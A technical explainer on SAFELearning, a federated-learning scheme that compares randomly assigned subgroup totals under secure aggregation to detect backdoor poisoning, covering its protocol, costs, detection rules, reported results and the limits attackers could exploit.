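The spread among subgroups also changes during training. In a run without attackers, Zhang and colleagues found that it started high and fell along with the training loss, so their detection threshold adapts to recent rounds. But magnitudes can also spike without an attack. Charles and colleagues trained a model on handwritten characters from 3,400 people, with no attackers, and counted the runs in which accuracy at least halved within a single round. This happened in none of the five runs with 10 clients per round and four of the five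 with 800, though the learning rates had been tuned for 10 clients. Each failure coincided with a spike in the magnitude of the averaged update. The researchers attribute the spikes to clients whose data fit the current model badly, which a larger sample is more likely to include. A server that treated such spikes as signs of an attack would have raised false alarms.

### Evidence from small random buckets

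Researchers studying *Byzantine* clients, meaning clients that may send anything, have separately explored averaging updates at random before looking for outliers. In Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, the server shuffles the updates, averages them in small buckets and passes the bucket averages to an existing robust rule, such as a median. A bucket is the same as a subgroup, except that the server can see the individual updates.

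Averaging clients in small groups before taking the median can bring the result closer to the true mean. Suppose half the clients hold the value +1, the other half hold −1, and one extra client holds either value. The true mean is close to 0, but the median is +1 or −1, so it leaves out half of the honest clients. If the server first averages random pairs, about half the pairs give 0, and the median is then usually 0.

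Karimireddy and colleagues tested this on handwritten digits, with 20 clients, uneven data and no attackers. Plain averaging reached an accuracy of 98.8%. The median of each parameter reached only 80.4%, and the geometric median (the point with the smallest total distance to all updates) reached 82.6%. When updates were first averaged in buckets of two, these accuracies rose to 95.6% and 97.3%. So robust rules can lose a lot of accuracy just because honest clients differ, and averaging only two updates at a time recovers much of it.

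Karimireddy and colleagues also proved that buckets of size n reduce the expected squared difference between honest values by a factor of n, but in the worst case multiply the attackers' share by n, because every attacker may spoil a different bucket. A rule that tolerates up to half of its inputs being malicious can therefore use buckets no larger than 0.5 divided by the attackers' share, which limits them to 18 clients when 27 of 999 are attackers. Subgroups of 37 are about twice as large, and in the worst case every one of them contains an attacker. Karimireddy and colleagues recommend buckets of just two, which would give clients very little privacy if the server saw the averages. Their experiments also test attacks on overall accuracy, not backdoors, so they support the principle of averaging more than its use against model replacement.

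Allouah, Gupta and colleagues (2023) object in *Fixing by Mixing* that random buckets reduce the variation among honest updates only on average, so an unlucky shuffle can leave it high. They tested four robust aggregation rules with 17 clients, four of them malicious, on digit data divided very unevenly among the clients, and recorded each rule's lowest accuracy across five attacks. Bucketing raised this accuracy for three of the rules, but never above 43%, and lowered it from 58% to 40% for the geometric median. Their own method, which replaces each update with the average of its nearest neighbours, achieved 70% to 79%. But it requires the server to measure distances between individual updates, which secure aggregation prevents. Nearly a quarter of the clients in this test were malicious, a much larger share than *SAFELearning* is designed for.

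Even if the server could see every update separately, an unusual one could come from an attacker or from an honest client with rare and valuable data. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that, because of this ambiguity, no algorithm can guarantee reaching the best model for the honest clients when their data differ. The unavoidable error grows with the attackers' share and with the variance among honest clients. They also identified an exception. If the model can fit every honest client's data at once, honest updates all shrink towards zero as training converges, and an attacker who is still trying to move the model becomes easier to detect.

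## How can the server compare subgroups without seeing individual updates?

*SAFELearning*, by Zhang and colleagues, gives the server the exact total for the whole round but only an approximate total for each subgroup. Its *oblivious random grouping* assigns clients to random subgroups in every round and hides the assignment from them until they have submitted their updates. Its *partial parameter disclosure* shows the server only the high-order bits (the leading binary digits) of each number in a subgroup's total.

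### Arranging the subgroups in a tree

The subgroups are the leaves of a tree in which every branching point has the same number of branches. Zhang and colleagues tested 1,000 clients in a tree with three levels of three-way branching, which gives 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 subgroups. The server computes each subgroup's total, then adds neighbouring totals together, level by level, up to the root. The tree also determines which clients mask each other's numbers.

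Each client receives a long random number as its identity. The server sorts the clients by identity and fills the subgroups in that order. Anyone who could choose identities, or adjust the tree after seeing them, could therefore decide which clients share a subgroup. A curious server might group one honest client with accomplices, then subtract their known contributions from the subgroup's total to recover the honest client's update.

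### Fixing identities before revealing the tree

To prevent this, the server and clients use *commitments*, the cryptographic equivalent of sealed envelopes. Nobody can read a committed value before its owner reveals it, and the owner cannot change it in the meantime. The steps are:

1. The server commits to a random number R_s.
2. Each client u sends a one-time public key and a commitment to its own random number R_u.
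3. When enough clients have joined, the server chooses the shape of the tree and publishes a commitment to it, along with a list of the clients' commitments.
4. The clients reveal their numbers to the server, which computes the identities and assigns the subgroups.
5. After submitting their masked parameters, clients can ask the server to publish the tree, the keys and the random numbers, and check the assignment.

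The initial identity of client u is HASH(R_s ‖ public key ‖ R_u), where ‖ joins the three values and HASH is a function with unpredictable output. The committed values already determine every identity when the server chooses the tree, but nobody can compute all the identities yet. The server therefore cannot fit the tree to the identities, and clients cannot search for a number that would put them in a particular place in the tree.

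A server working with malicious clients could still try many values of R_s and R_u in advance until those clients' identities all began with several zeros, which would place them next to each other in the sorted list. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues compute each client's final identity by combining the initial identities of all the *other* clients with XOR, a bit-by-bit operation that gives 1 where two bits differ, and hashing the result. A client's own number then has no influence on its position, and one unpredictable number among the others is enough to make that position unpredictable.

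Zhang and colleagues conclude that even malicious clients and a compromised server cannot steer the assignment, because they cannot change what they committed to. Commitments alone do not prevent steering, however, because malicious clients can still refuse to reveal their numbers. A server that had already received the honest clients' numbers could work out which malicious clients should drop out to produce the arrangement most useful to the attack. With ten malicious clients, it could choose from up to 1,024 arrangements. This choice is still far from free, and parties that follow the protocol would not manipulate the assignment this way.

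The server knows the subgroup assignment before clients submit, since it has to connect masking partners. The paper's introduction describes membership as hidden from the server too, which is hard to reconcile with this step. The commitments prevent the server from choosing the assignment, but it can still see it.

### Separate trees for secret shares and masks

The clients run this procedure twice, with different keys, to create two trees with independent assignments. One is the masking tree, which determines whose parameters the server adds together, and the other is the sharing tree, which determines who holds the backup shares the server needs when clients drop out.

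In the 2017 protocol of Bonawitz and colleagues, each client gives shares of its secrets to all the others. Here, each client gives them only to the other members of its sharing subgroup, and any t members can rebuild a secret. Much of the saving in computation comes from sharing within groups of n clients instead of among all N.

Zhang and colleagues justify the second tree only by noting that sharing and masking have different security requirements. The second tree also prevents attackers from using their sharing subgroups to learn about their masking subgroups. Every client exchanges keys with everyone in its sharing subgroup, so attackers there could recognise one another, but the masking subgroups are assigned independently.

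### Finding masking partners without revealing the subgroup

*SAFELearning* arranges each masking subgroup in a ring, ordered by identity, and each client exchanges masks only with the κ clients before it and the κ after it. If every client exchanged masks with every other client in the subgroup, any two attackers there would share a mask and could tell that they were in the same subgroup. In their timing comparison, Zhang and colleagues set κ = 4, so each client had eight partners.

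The server also disguises the clients' public keys. Otherwise, two attackers on either side of an honest client in the ring would both receive that client's key, and by comparing keys they would learn that they were in the same subgroup.

In an ordinary Diffie–Hellman exchange, client u has a secret number a and publishes the public key g^a, where g is a public number and all arithmetic is modulo a large prime. Client v has a secret number b and publishes g^b. Both clients can compute g^(ab), but an observer who sees only the public keys cannot feasibly do so. In the randomised version, the server picks a fresh random number r for each pair of clients and raises both public keys to the power r before forwarding them. Both clients then compute g^(abr).

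For example, suppose g = 5 and numbers wrap around at 23. Client u's secret is 6 and client v's is 15, so their public keys are 8 and 19, and the ordinary exchange gives them a shared value of 2. If the server picks r = 3, it sends client v 8³, which wraps around to 6, and sends client u 19³, which wraps around to 5. Client u then computes 5⁶ and client v computes 6¹⁵. Both get 8, which is the original shared value raised to the power r, or 2³. Another partner of client u would receive a different power of u's key and could not match it with the one sent to v.

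The "oblivious" guarantee covers only attackers who are not masking partners. Zhang and colleagues prove that two such attackers in the same subgroup learn nothing about whether they share it. Partners can find out by comparing their shared keys. In a subgroup of 37, two attackers have an 8 in 36 chance (22%) of being partners when κ = 4 and a 5.6% chance when κ = 1.

Attackers can also find each other through a chain, in which A recognises B and B recognises C. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound of kκ/n^(k−1) on the chance that all k attackers in a subgroup form one chain. For three attackers with κ = 4 and n = 37, this bound is 0.9%. Counting the arrangements directly gives 592 out of 7,770, or 7.6%, so the formula understates the chance here.

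A small κ hides attackers from one another better, but it also weakens honest clients' privacy. *Zeph* (2021), a system for privacy-preserving data streams, states that pairwise masks are secure as long as the non-colluding clients still form a connected network. On a ring with κ = 1, a client is cut off if both its neighbours collude. If 10% of clients pass their keys to the server, this happens to about 1% of honest clients in each round. The server could then remove most of the masks from such a client's parameters and read their high-order bits. With κ = 4, all eight partners would have to collude, and the chance of that is about one in 100 million.

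*FED-χ²* (2021), which runs statistical tests on federated data, uses a similar ring for secure aggregation. It shuffles the clients randomly around the ring, then links each one to a fixed number of its nearest neighbours, forming a *Harary graph*.

### Masks within and between subgroups

Each client now masks and submits its trained parameters x_u rather than its update x_u − X(t). The server knows X(t), so it can convert a subgroup's total parameters into its total update. The masks that clients share with their partners on the ring hide each client's parameters but cancel when the server adds up the subgroup.

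Further masks hide the subgroup totals from the server. At every level of the tree, each client exchanges these masks with the clients in the same position in the two neighbouring branches. In the three-level, 27-subgroup layout, each client therefore has six such partners. The masks remain in a subgroup's total and cancel only when the server adds the neighbouring branches to it.

Each client also adds a private mask, which the server later removes using the shares. With κ = 4, each client needs 8 + 6 + 1 = 15 masks. In the 2017 protocol, each client in a round of 1,000 clients needs 999 pairwise masks and a private one.

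### Leaving the high-order bits unmasked

In *SAFELearning*, the masks between subgroups cover only the low-order bits, because the server would learn nothing about separate subgroups if the masks covered every bit. Clients first convert their parameters to fixed-point numbers, which have a set number of binary digits. Zhang and colleagues cite earlier work in which using 14-bit fixed-point numbers instead of the usual 32-bit format reduced accuracy by only 0.05% on two image datasets.

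A cut-off R_H separates the bits that the server may read from the rest. Before using a mask between subgroups, each client sets all of the mask's bits from R_H upwards to zero. Masks within a subgroup keep their full length.

As an example, take one parameter, eight-bit arithmetic that wraps around at 256, and R_H = 16, so that the last four bits stay masked. Subgroup P has three clients with the values 21, 18 and 14. Subgroup Q has 20, 70 and 17, and its second client is the attacker. Each client in P shares one mask with the client in the same position in Q. The full masks are 1011 0110, 0101 1001 and 1110 0011. After the clients clear the first four bits, the masks become 6, 9 and 3, which add up to 18. Clients in P add their masks, and clients in Q subtract them.

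| | Subgroup P | Subgroup Q |
|---|---|---|
| True total | 53 = 0011 0101 | 107 = 0110 1011 |
| Shortened masks | +18 | −18 |
| Total the server sees | 71 = 0100 0111 | 89 = 0101 1001 |
| High-order bits | 0100 | 0101 |

The two totals still add up to 160, so the global sum is exact. P added three masks, each between 0 and 15, so the server can infer that P's true total is between 26 and 71. By the same reasoning, Q's is between 89 and 134. The server can therefore determine that Q's total is larger without learning either total exactly. With full-length masks, the server would have received 39 and 121, and could not have inferred anything about either subgroup from its number.

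### Carries and negative numbers

In the example, the server reads P's high-order bits as 0100 when they are really 0011, and Q's as 0101 when they are 0110. The masks affect only the low-order bits at first, but adding them can carry a 1 into the high-order bits, and subtracting them can borrow a 1 from the high-order bits. Zhang and colleagues define the disclosed quantity as the sum of each client's high-order part, which for P would be 16 + 16 + 0 = 32. However, the high-order part of P's true total is 48, and the server reads 64. Zhang and colleagues give no rule for reconciling these three values.

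The discrepancy grows with the number of masks. In the 27-subgroup layout, a subgroup of 37 clients adds or subtracts 37 × 6 = 222 shortened masks. In the masking formula, the client with the lower identity adds the mask and its partner subtracts it. A subgroup that comes first at every level would therefore only add masks, which would raise its total by about 111 R_H, or its average by 3 R_H. The average of a subgroup that comes last at every level would fall by the same amount. The server could mistake the 6 R_H difference between the two averages for a sign of poisoning.

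The server can correct this problem because it knows the tree and can subtract the masks' expected effect. This leaves a random error with a standard deviation of about 4.3 R_H in the total and 0.12 R_H in the average. That is small compared with one step of the coarse scale, so carries need not make the comparison unreliable.

The protocol also needs a rule for negative numbers. Zhang and colleagues assume that every submitted number lies between 0 and an upper limit R_U, but model parameters are often negative. In eight-bit arithmetic, −1 wraps around to 255 (1111 1111 in binary), so a total just below zero would be read as a very large number. Even a positive total can fall below zero when clients subtract masks. For example, 10 − 18 becomes 248.

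Either of two standard conventions would solve this. The server could read the upper half of the range as negative numbers, or each client could add a fixed offset before masking. With an offset of 32, for instance, the server would subtract 96 from the total of three clients. The range must also be wide enough for the largest total. *ByzSecAgg* (Jahani-Nezhad, Maddah-Ali and Caire, 2023), a different scheme that combines secure aggregation with outlier detection, explicitly requires a range large enough that sums never reach its boundary.

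A lower cut-off R_H lets the server see smaller differences between subgroups but reveals more about the clients. Zhang and colleagues derive a value at which, by their measure, the subgroup readings reveal no more than the global model does.

### Whom the protocol trusts

*SAFELearning* assumes an *honest-but-curious* server, which follows the protocol but may try to learn from what it receives, possibly with help from a limited number of clients. The server's operator must also want to prevent poisoning, since the server could defeat the defence by telling attackers which subgroups they are in. A trusted third party authenticates every client and issues its keys. Attackers may share everything they know, including secret keys, but must be a small minority. Enough clients in each subgroup must also stay online for the server to rebuild missing secrets.

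The assumption about the server is particularly important here because a client cannot tell whether a disguised key really comes from another client. A dishonest server could make up keys for a client's partners, compute all of that client's masks and read its parameters. The check at the end of the round cannot prevent this, because the client has already sent its parameters by then.

Dishonest servers are a problem for secure aggregation more generally. *Secure Aggregation Is Not All You Need* (2022), which reviews *SAFELearning* among other work, notes that Pasquini and colleagues claimed their attacks would work on any secure aggregation protocol.

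### What it costs

For a model with m parameters, each client's computation grows as O(N + n² + m), up to constant factors, compared with O(N² + mN) in the 2017 protocol. The N comes from checking the random assignment, the n² from creating secret shares within a subgroup, and the m from masking the parameters with a roughly constant number of masks. For the keyboard model with 1.4 million parameters, each client generates 21 million random numbers for 15 masks, compared with 1.4 billion for 1,000 masks.

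Zhang and colleagues measured running times on a desktop computer with a six-core Intel processor. Each client submitted 100,000 ten-byte numbers, and 15% of clients dropped out at the worst moment, after sharing their secrets but before submitting their numbers.

| Clients | Subgroups | Time per client | Data per client | Server time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4 | 1.17 s | 1.51 MB | 209 s |
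| 1,000 | 8 | 0.57 s | 1.40 MB | 207 s |
| 1,000 | 27 | 0.20 s | 1.33 MB | 191 s |
| 1,500 | 4 | 1.88 s | 1.77 MB | 312 s |
| 1,500 | 8 | 0.90 s | 1.61 MB | 310 s |
| 1,500 | 27 | 0.30 s | 1.50 MB | 288 s |

Smaller subgroups mainly save time for clients. With 1,000 clients, going from four subgroups to 27 cuts each client's work by 83% but the server's time by only 9%. The protocol's extra traffic is between a third and three-quarters of the 1 MB that the masked numbers take up.

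The test used a small model, whereas ResNet-18, the image classifier in the same paper's backdoor experiments, has about 11 million parameters. If the server's time grew in proportion to model size, a round with 1,000 clients would take the same desktop almost six hours. A data centre would be much faster, but Google's production rounds took only two to three minutes in total.

The paper gives the growth of the server's computation as O(mN + nN) in its table and conclusion, but as O(mnN + N²) in its introduction. In the timing comparison with the 2017 protocol, the two servers took almost the same time when no clients dropped out. *SAFELearning* was faster when clients did drop out, because the older server must remove a mask for nearly all the other clients each time one drops out.

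By then, *Secure Single-Server Vector Aggregation with (Poly)Logarithmic Overhead* (Bell, Bonawitz and colleagues, 2020) had improved on the efficiency of the 2017 protocol. Each client's overhead grows only as a power of the logarithm of the number of clients, N. Clients also exchange masks with only a few neighbours, which *DisAgg* explains cuts the server's communication and checking from O(N²) to O(N log N). *SAFELearning* adds the comparison between subgroups, but each client's overhead still includes a term that grows with N because every client checks the whole assignment.

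Zhang and colleagues published the journal version in *IEEE Transactions on Information Forensics and Security* in May 2023. It has the same two components and randomised key exchange. The abstract omits the earlier headline figure for backdoor accuracy and adds that the method is robust to faulty as well as malicious participants and needs less communication and computation than "the state-of-art secure aggregation protocol".

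## How does the server decide which subgroups to discard, and how well does it work?

Once the server has an approximate total for every subgroup, it must decide which subgroups to keep. Zhang and colleagues give different rules for this in different versions of the *SAFELearning* paper. In one version, the server checks whether the subgroups differ more than they did in recent rounds (the *spread rule*). In another, it looks for outliers within the current round alone (the *outlier rule*). The two rules fail in different ways when there are many attackers.

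### The spread rule

In the version with the spread rule, Algorithm 1 has these steps:

1. For each subgroup, the server computes the Euclidean distance between the subgroup's coarse aggregate and the current global model.
2. It computes the standard deviation of these distances.
3. It averages the standard deviations of the last T rounds and multiplies the result by a constant, ρ, to get a threshold.
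4. If the current standard deviation is above the threshold, the server replaces the farthest subgroup's aggregate with the global model and computes the standard deviation again.
5. It repeats step 4 until the standard deviation is no longer above the threshold.

If the server replaces a subgroup's aggregate, that subgroup does not change the model in that round, except through whatever remains in the bits the server cannot read.

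Suppose there are six subgroups, the recent standard deviations average 0.2, and ρ = 1.2, so that the threshold is 0.24.

| Stage | Distances | Standard deviation | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 3.0 | 0.98 | Replace the sixth subgroup |
| After one replacement | 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0 | 0.20 | Stop |

The server removes the outlier and keeps the rest. The initial test depends on how much the distances differ, not how large they are, so a shift that affects all subgroups equally has no effect on it. For example, adding 2 to every distance gives 2.2, 2.3, 2.4, 2.5, 2.6 and 5.0, which have the same standard deviation as the original distances, 0.98.

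The server again replaces the sixth subgroup, and its distance becomes 0, which is now far from the other five values. The standard deviation falls only to 0.90, so the server also replaces an honest subgroup, the one at 2.6. That adds another zero, and the standard deviation rises to 1.11. Further replacements bring it to 1.15, 1.06, 0.82 and finally 0, when the server has replaced all six subgroups and the model is unchanged.

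If one of 27 subgroups has a distance of zero and the other 26 have equal distances, the standard deviation is 0.19 times that shared distance. So if honest subgroups lie at similar distances well away from zero, the rule can stop after one replacement only if the threshold is at least 0.19 times their distance. Leaving replaced subgroups out of the calculation would be a simple fix.

The value of ρ also affects how often the server raises a false alarm when nobody is attacking. If honest distances follow a normal distribution of constant width, the standard deviation of 27 of them exceeds its usual value by 20% in about 7% of rounds by chance. At ρ = 1.5, false alarms would occur in only about 0.03% of rounds, but attackers could increase the spread further without being detected. False alarms should be rarer while the spread is falling, as it did in Zhang and colleagues' run without attackers,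 because the threshold still reflects earlier, larger values.

### The outlier rule

The outlier rule doesn't use earlier rounds. It gives each distance d a score, which Zhang and colleagues call the abnormal factor:

(d − mean of the other distances) × (largest distance − smallest distance) / (standard deviation of the other distances)

The server flags all subgroups with a score of 1 or more, removes them from the list and repeats the test until it flags no more. In the first example, the distance of 3.0 has a score of about 51. After the server removes it, the highest remaining score is 0.89, for the distance of 0.6, so the server stops.

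Without the middle factor, the score would be a common measure of how many standard deviations a value lies from the others. Zhang and colleagues added this factor to prevent false alarms near convergence, when honest subgroups are so similar that a tiny difference amounts to several standard deviations. However, it makes the score depend on the scale of the distances. Doubling the five honest distances doubles their scores, and the highest becomes 1.79. The server would then flag that subgroup and two more, one after another, until only two remained and the formula divided by zero. A fixed cut-off of 1 may therefore suit one model or stage of training but not another.

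Zhang and colleagues considered rejecting the whole round when the server finds a suspicious subgroup, but they note that this could alert the attackers and let them adjust. Instead, they replace the subgroup's high-order bits with those of the global model. The server leaves the low-order bits in place because they are still masked, so a poisoned contribution small enough to affect only those bits remains.

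### How the tests worked

Zhang and colleagues simulated 1,000 clients in 27 subgroups. The clients trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, and the attackers used the three car backdoors from Bagdasaryan and colleagues.

The researchers distributed the images differently for the two versions. For the spread rule, they drew each client's mix of classes from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard way to generate random proportions, with parameter 0.9. Lower values make the clients' data more uneven. At 0.9 the mixes differ considerably, but few clients hold only one or two classes. For the outlier rule, each client received 500 images at random. This took 500,000 draws from a training set of 50,000, so each image went to about ten clients. The clients' data were therefore much alike, which makes honest subgroups easier to tell from poisoned ones.

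Most attacks began when the model had nearly converged and lasted one round or five. In the outlier-rule experiments, the model started with 92.46% accuracy on ordinary images and 0% on the backdoor. The attackers all sent the same update, and they gave equal weight to classifying images as they wanted and to staying close to an honest model. The server saw the integer part of each number in a subgroup's aggregate.

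Zhang and colleagues first tested the attack against ordinary secure aggregation, with 27 attackers. With a suitable scale factor, it always succeeded and had little effect on ordinary accuracy. That factor was around N/(ηa), or about 3,700 at the stated learning rate of 0.01. Attacks spread over five rounds needed a much smaller factor in each round. They also did less damage if the attackers overshot, because they could correct the error in the next round.

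The researchers then measured the defence in four ways:

- The *detection rate* is the share of rounds with attackers in which the server detected an attack.
- The *correction rate* is the share of attackers whose subgroups the server flagged.
- The *false positive rate* is the number of honest subgroups that the server flagged, divided by the number of all subgroups.
- *After-attack accuracy* is the resulting model's accuracy on ordinary images and on the backdoor.

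The false positive rate is lower than readers might expect, because its denominator includes poisoned subgroups. With 100 attackers, so few subgroups are clean that discarding every clean one would give an average false positive rate of only about 2%. The rate also excludes honest clients whose updates are discarded because they share a subgroup with an attacker.

### Results near convergence

With the spread rule at ρ = 1.2, the server detected 100% of late attacks in most settings. The correction rate was close to 100%, and there were no false positives. The outlier rule also achieved 100% detection and no false positives in most settings.

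These are good results for large, sudden attacks, but late attacks are a lenient test of how much the defence harms the model's ordinary accuracy. A model that has nearly finished training loses little if the server ignores honest updates for a few rounds. A server that discarded all 27 subgroups would achieve perfect detection and correction, keep backdoor accuracy at 0% and preserve nearly all of the model's ordinary accuracy. Only the false positive rate would show that it was discarding honest updates.

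A five-round attack also leaves few chances for false alarms. At the 7% rate calculated above, the chance of having none in five rounds is about 70%. Over the 3,000 rounds that Google's keyboard model needed, there would be about 200.

With the outlier rule, the correction rate did not depend on the scale factor or on whether the attack lasted one round or five. Zhang and colleagues explain that a larger factor changes the size of the disturbance but not which subgroups contain attackers. This can hold only while the poisoned updates are large enough to stand out. Backdoor accuracy increased with the scale factor because the few attackers the server missed had more influence.

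The number of attackers mattered more. The correction rate fell when the number of attackers rose but their combined scale factor stayed the same. With fewer attackers than honest subgroups, backdoor accuracy stayed close to 0%. With more attackers than subgroups, it ranged from 0% to about 25% after one-round attacks, and Zhang and colleagues describe it as much higher after five-round attacks.

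They also varied the number of subgroups while keeping the scale factor at 1,000:

| Subgroups | Malicious clients | Ordinary accuracy | Backdoor accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1% | 89.92% | 28.21% |
| 4 | 5% | 86.06% | 65.98% |
| 4 | 10% | 83.64% | 87.64% |
| 8 | 1% | 91.49% | 16.58% |
| 8 | 5% | 87.89% | 61.78% |
| 8 | 10% | 85.60% | 85.54% |
| 27 | 1% | 92.46% | 0% |
| 27 | 5% | 91.87% | 9.71% |
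| 27 | 10% | 91.90% | 8.20% |

The abstract's claim that *SAFELearning* reduces backdoor accuracy from 100% to 8.2% comes from the last row. With four or eight subgroups and the same share of attackers, the defence barely works.

Part of the reason is that attackers spread more evenly over a few large subgroups than over many small ones. With 100 attackers, the number in each subgroup typically deviates from the average by 16% if there are four subgroups, 25% if there are eight and 48% if there are 27. With 27, the server can remove the subgroups with the most attackers, and too few attackers may remain to install the backdoor in one round.

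The table also varies the number of attackers and the strength of their combined attack together. If each attacker used a factor of 1,000, as the paper's definition of the scale factor implies, then 100 attackers supplied exactly the scaling needed for full replacement at η = 0.01, 50 supplied half of it, and ten (the 1% rows) supplied a tenth. The 0% in one of the 1% rows therefore does not show that the server would stop ten attackers who each used the full factor of 10,000.

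All of these results come from one dataset and one model, and nearly all the attacks enlarged their updates. The figures are averages over repeated runs, but the paper doesn't report how many runs there were or how much the results varied between them.

### When training stalls

Zhang and colleagues also tested the spread rule against attackers who were present from the start of training. Once attackers outnumbered subgroups, training stalled.

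With that many attackers, most subgroups are usually poisoned, and by different amounts. Replacing the farthest one still leaves a wide spread, so the server continues until it has replaced most or all of them. The global model then barely changes. The outlier rule compares each subgroup with others that are also poisoned, so it tends to stop too early and let part of the attack through.

Stalling does block the backdoor. It also does less harm than a hostile client can do under plain averaging, where one enormous update can ruin the model in a single round. If the model already works well, losing a few rounds may matter little.

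Early in training, attackers can stop the project simply by stalling the model. This takes no backdoor or concealment, only conspicuous updates in every round. With 27 subgroups, 28 attackers, or 2.8% of 1,000 clients, are enough to outnumber the subgroups. Smaller numbers of attackers also slow training, because the server discards honest updates along with the poisoned ones.

The server also can't exclude individual attackers, because it only learns which subgroups look suspicious. Xhemrishi, Östman and colleagues raise this objection in *FedGT* (2023) to an earlier tree-based method that matches *SAFELearning*. Their method puts each client in several overlapping groups, so the pattern of suspicious groups can indicate which clients are malicious.

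A *SAFELearning* server could try something similar over time, since it knows who was in each subgroup. With five attackers who are always selected, an honest client would share a subgroup with at least one of them in about 17% of rounds, while each attacker's subgroup would be poisoned every time, so their records would soon differ. But if the server discards every subgroup in every round, all clients have the same record. And in a system with millions of phones, few clients return often enough to build up a record.

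Zhang and colleagues suggest that when there are too many attackers, the server could lower the learning rate, restrict the numerical range of submitted parameters or use more subgroups than there are attackers. But a lower learning rate also slows honest training, and if 100 of 1,000 clients were attackers, the server would need more than 100 subgroups, with an average of fewer than ten clients in each.

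### Later comparisons

There appears to be no published independent replication of these detection results, although the journal version had 37 Scopus citations when Zhang and colleagues' university recorded them. Later papers mostly discuss the design without running it. In a table of features in *EBS-CFL*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) credit *SAFELearning* with resisting malicious clients using only one server. They criticise it for supporting only plain federated averaging, whereas their own scheme can train separate models for groups of clients with different data.

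Xhemrishi and colleagues call the tree-based method the closest to their own, *FedGT*. They describe it as repeatedly removing outliers using a variance threshold, which fits the spread rule. Their experiments don't show which of the two methods detects more attacks, because they compare *FedGT* only with using no defence, an ideal server that knows who the attackers are, and a method based on the geometric median.

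*ClusterGuard*, by Zhao, Wan and Guan, also tests group aggregates and has a similar limit on the number of attackers. It assumes fewer attackers than clusters, so that at least one cluster is entirely honest. It reports accuracy comparable to the original model's when 20% of clients are malicious. For the assumption to hold at that share, each cluster would need fewer than five members.

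## Can colluding attackers make the subgroups look alike?

Comparing subgroups works because chance puts more attackers in some than in others. Attackers can make the subgroups look more alike by finding out who is in which subgroup and dividing the poisoning among themselves to match. The subgroups can also look more alike if there are many attackers, even without this coordination. *SAFELearning* makes the coordination difficult, but it deals with large numbers of attackers mostly by assuming that there are few.

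### If attackers knew their subgroups

If every subgroup contained at least one attacker, and the attackers knew which subgroup each of them was in, they could divide the required total equally among subgroups instead of among themselves. Every subgroup's average would then shift by the same δ/η, and no comparison within the round could detect the attack. To prevent this, Zhang and colleagues hide subgroup membership until clients have submitted their updates. They also hide the number of subgroups and suggest changing it between rounds, so that attackers cannot estimate how many accomplices share their subgroup.

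Zhang and colleagues see a danger once attackers outnumber subgroups, but to make the subgroups look alike, colluding attackers need at least one member in every subgroup. When 27 attackers are randomly assigned among 27 subgroups of 37 clients, about ten subgroups usually have no attackers. Even with 100 attackers, at least one subgroup has none in about 41% of rounds.

Clean subgroups limit what coordination can achieve, because the others must carry the whole shift. If c of the G subgroups are clean, the spread of the shifts cannot be less than

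(‖δ‖/η) · √(c/(G−c))

With η = 1 and a target shift of magnitude 0.5, as before, five attackers in five different subgroups produce a spread of at least 1.05. With 27 attackers and ten clean subgroups, the minimum spread is 0.38, compared with 0.48 if the attackers know nothing about subgroup membership. Keeping membership secret therefore helps only modestly against 27 attackers, but much more against 100, who could otherwise reduce the spread to zero in most rounds.

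If there are fewer attackers (a) than subgroups (G), at least G − a subgroups are always clean, so some contrast must remain, though it may be too small to detect. If 26 attackers landed in 26 different subgroups, the minimum spread would be only 0.10, and the single clean subgroup would be the outlier. The chance of that arrangement is about one in a billion.

A guarantee that also covers unlucky arrangements must allow far fewer attackers. *Secure Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning via Clustering* (2021), which also runs secure aggregation in clusters, proves that in the worst case clustering divides the tolerable number of attackers by the cluster size. A rule that tolerates just under half of 999 clients would tolerate only 13 attackers in total if the clients were grouped into clusters of 37. The proof assumes that every attacker lands in a different cluster. According to the paper,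 random assignment usually does better.

### Large numbers without coordination

Attackers who know nothing about membership also benefit from numbers. The spread formula derived earlier gives these values for 999 clients in 27 subgroups:

| Attackers | Average per subgroup | Magnitude of each attacker's update | Spread of shifts | Spread relative to mean shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 | 18.5 | 0.48 | 97% |
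| 100 | 3.7 | 5.0 | 0.24 | 48% |
| 270 | 10 | 1.85 | 0.13 | 27% |

The damage to the global model is the same in every row. With 270 attackers, each subgroup typically contains between about 7 and 13 of them, a smaller relative difference than between zero and two. Each attacker's update is also slightly smaller than an honest update of magnitude 2.

For honest updates of that size, the attackers' spread is 1.5 times the typical honest distance with 27 attackers, 0.75 times with 100 and 0.41 times with 270. The attackers can achieve this without communicating during the round, as long as they share a target and know roughly how many of them are taking part.

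### Rounds in which every subgroup is contaminated

Zhang and colleagues argue that the spread rule still works when every subgroup contains attackers, because the server then replaces them all and abandons the round.

Whether this happens depends on how the spread compares with its level in earlier rounds. The next table shows estimates of how many times larger an attack makes the standard deviation of the subgroups' distances. The estimates assume that honest updates have no common direction, that the attackers' shift is at right angles to them, and that the honest updates' squared magnitudes have a standard deviation equal to their mean.

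| Attackers | Honest updates of magnitude 2 | Honest updates of magnitude 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 14 times | 4.2 times |
| 100 | 7 times | 1.9 times |
| 270 | 4 times | 1.1 times |

The claim holds up well near convergence, when honest updates are small. Even 270 attackers then push the spread far above a threshold of 1.2 times its recent average. But if honest updates still have magnitude 5, the same attack raises the spread by only about 9%, and the server accepts the round.

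Without the record of earlier rounds, which the outlier rule does not use, 27 contaminated subgroups can look like 27 honest ones with somewhat more varied data. The record helps only if those rounds were mostly clean.

If attackers evened out the subgroups, the spread between them would not rise, so comparing it with earlier rounds would not reveal the attack. The server would need to compare the size of the overall change with earlier rounds instead, using the ordinary total that plain secure aggregation also provides. If honest updates have magnitude 2 and largely cancel, they move the global model by about 0.06 per round, so a shift of 0.5 is about eight times the usual movement. If they have magnitude 5, the same shift is still more than three times the usual movement. But early in training, honest updates share a direction and move the model a long way, so such a shift could easily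 go unnoticed.

Dividing the clients into subgroups therefore adds little once attackers are in every subgroup. The attack may be easier to detect from the total, and the server has no clean subgroups to keep.

### Keeping out fake clients

The defence therefore depends on limiting the number of attackers. The easiest way to add attackers is to register many fake clients, known as *Sybils*, and *SAFELearning* relies on its trusted party to keep them out.

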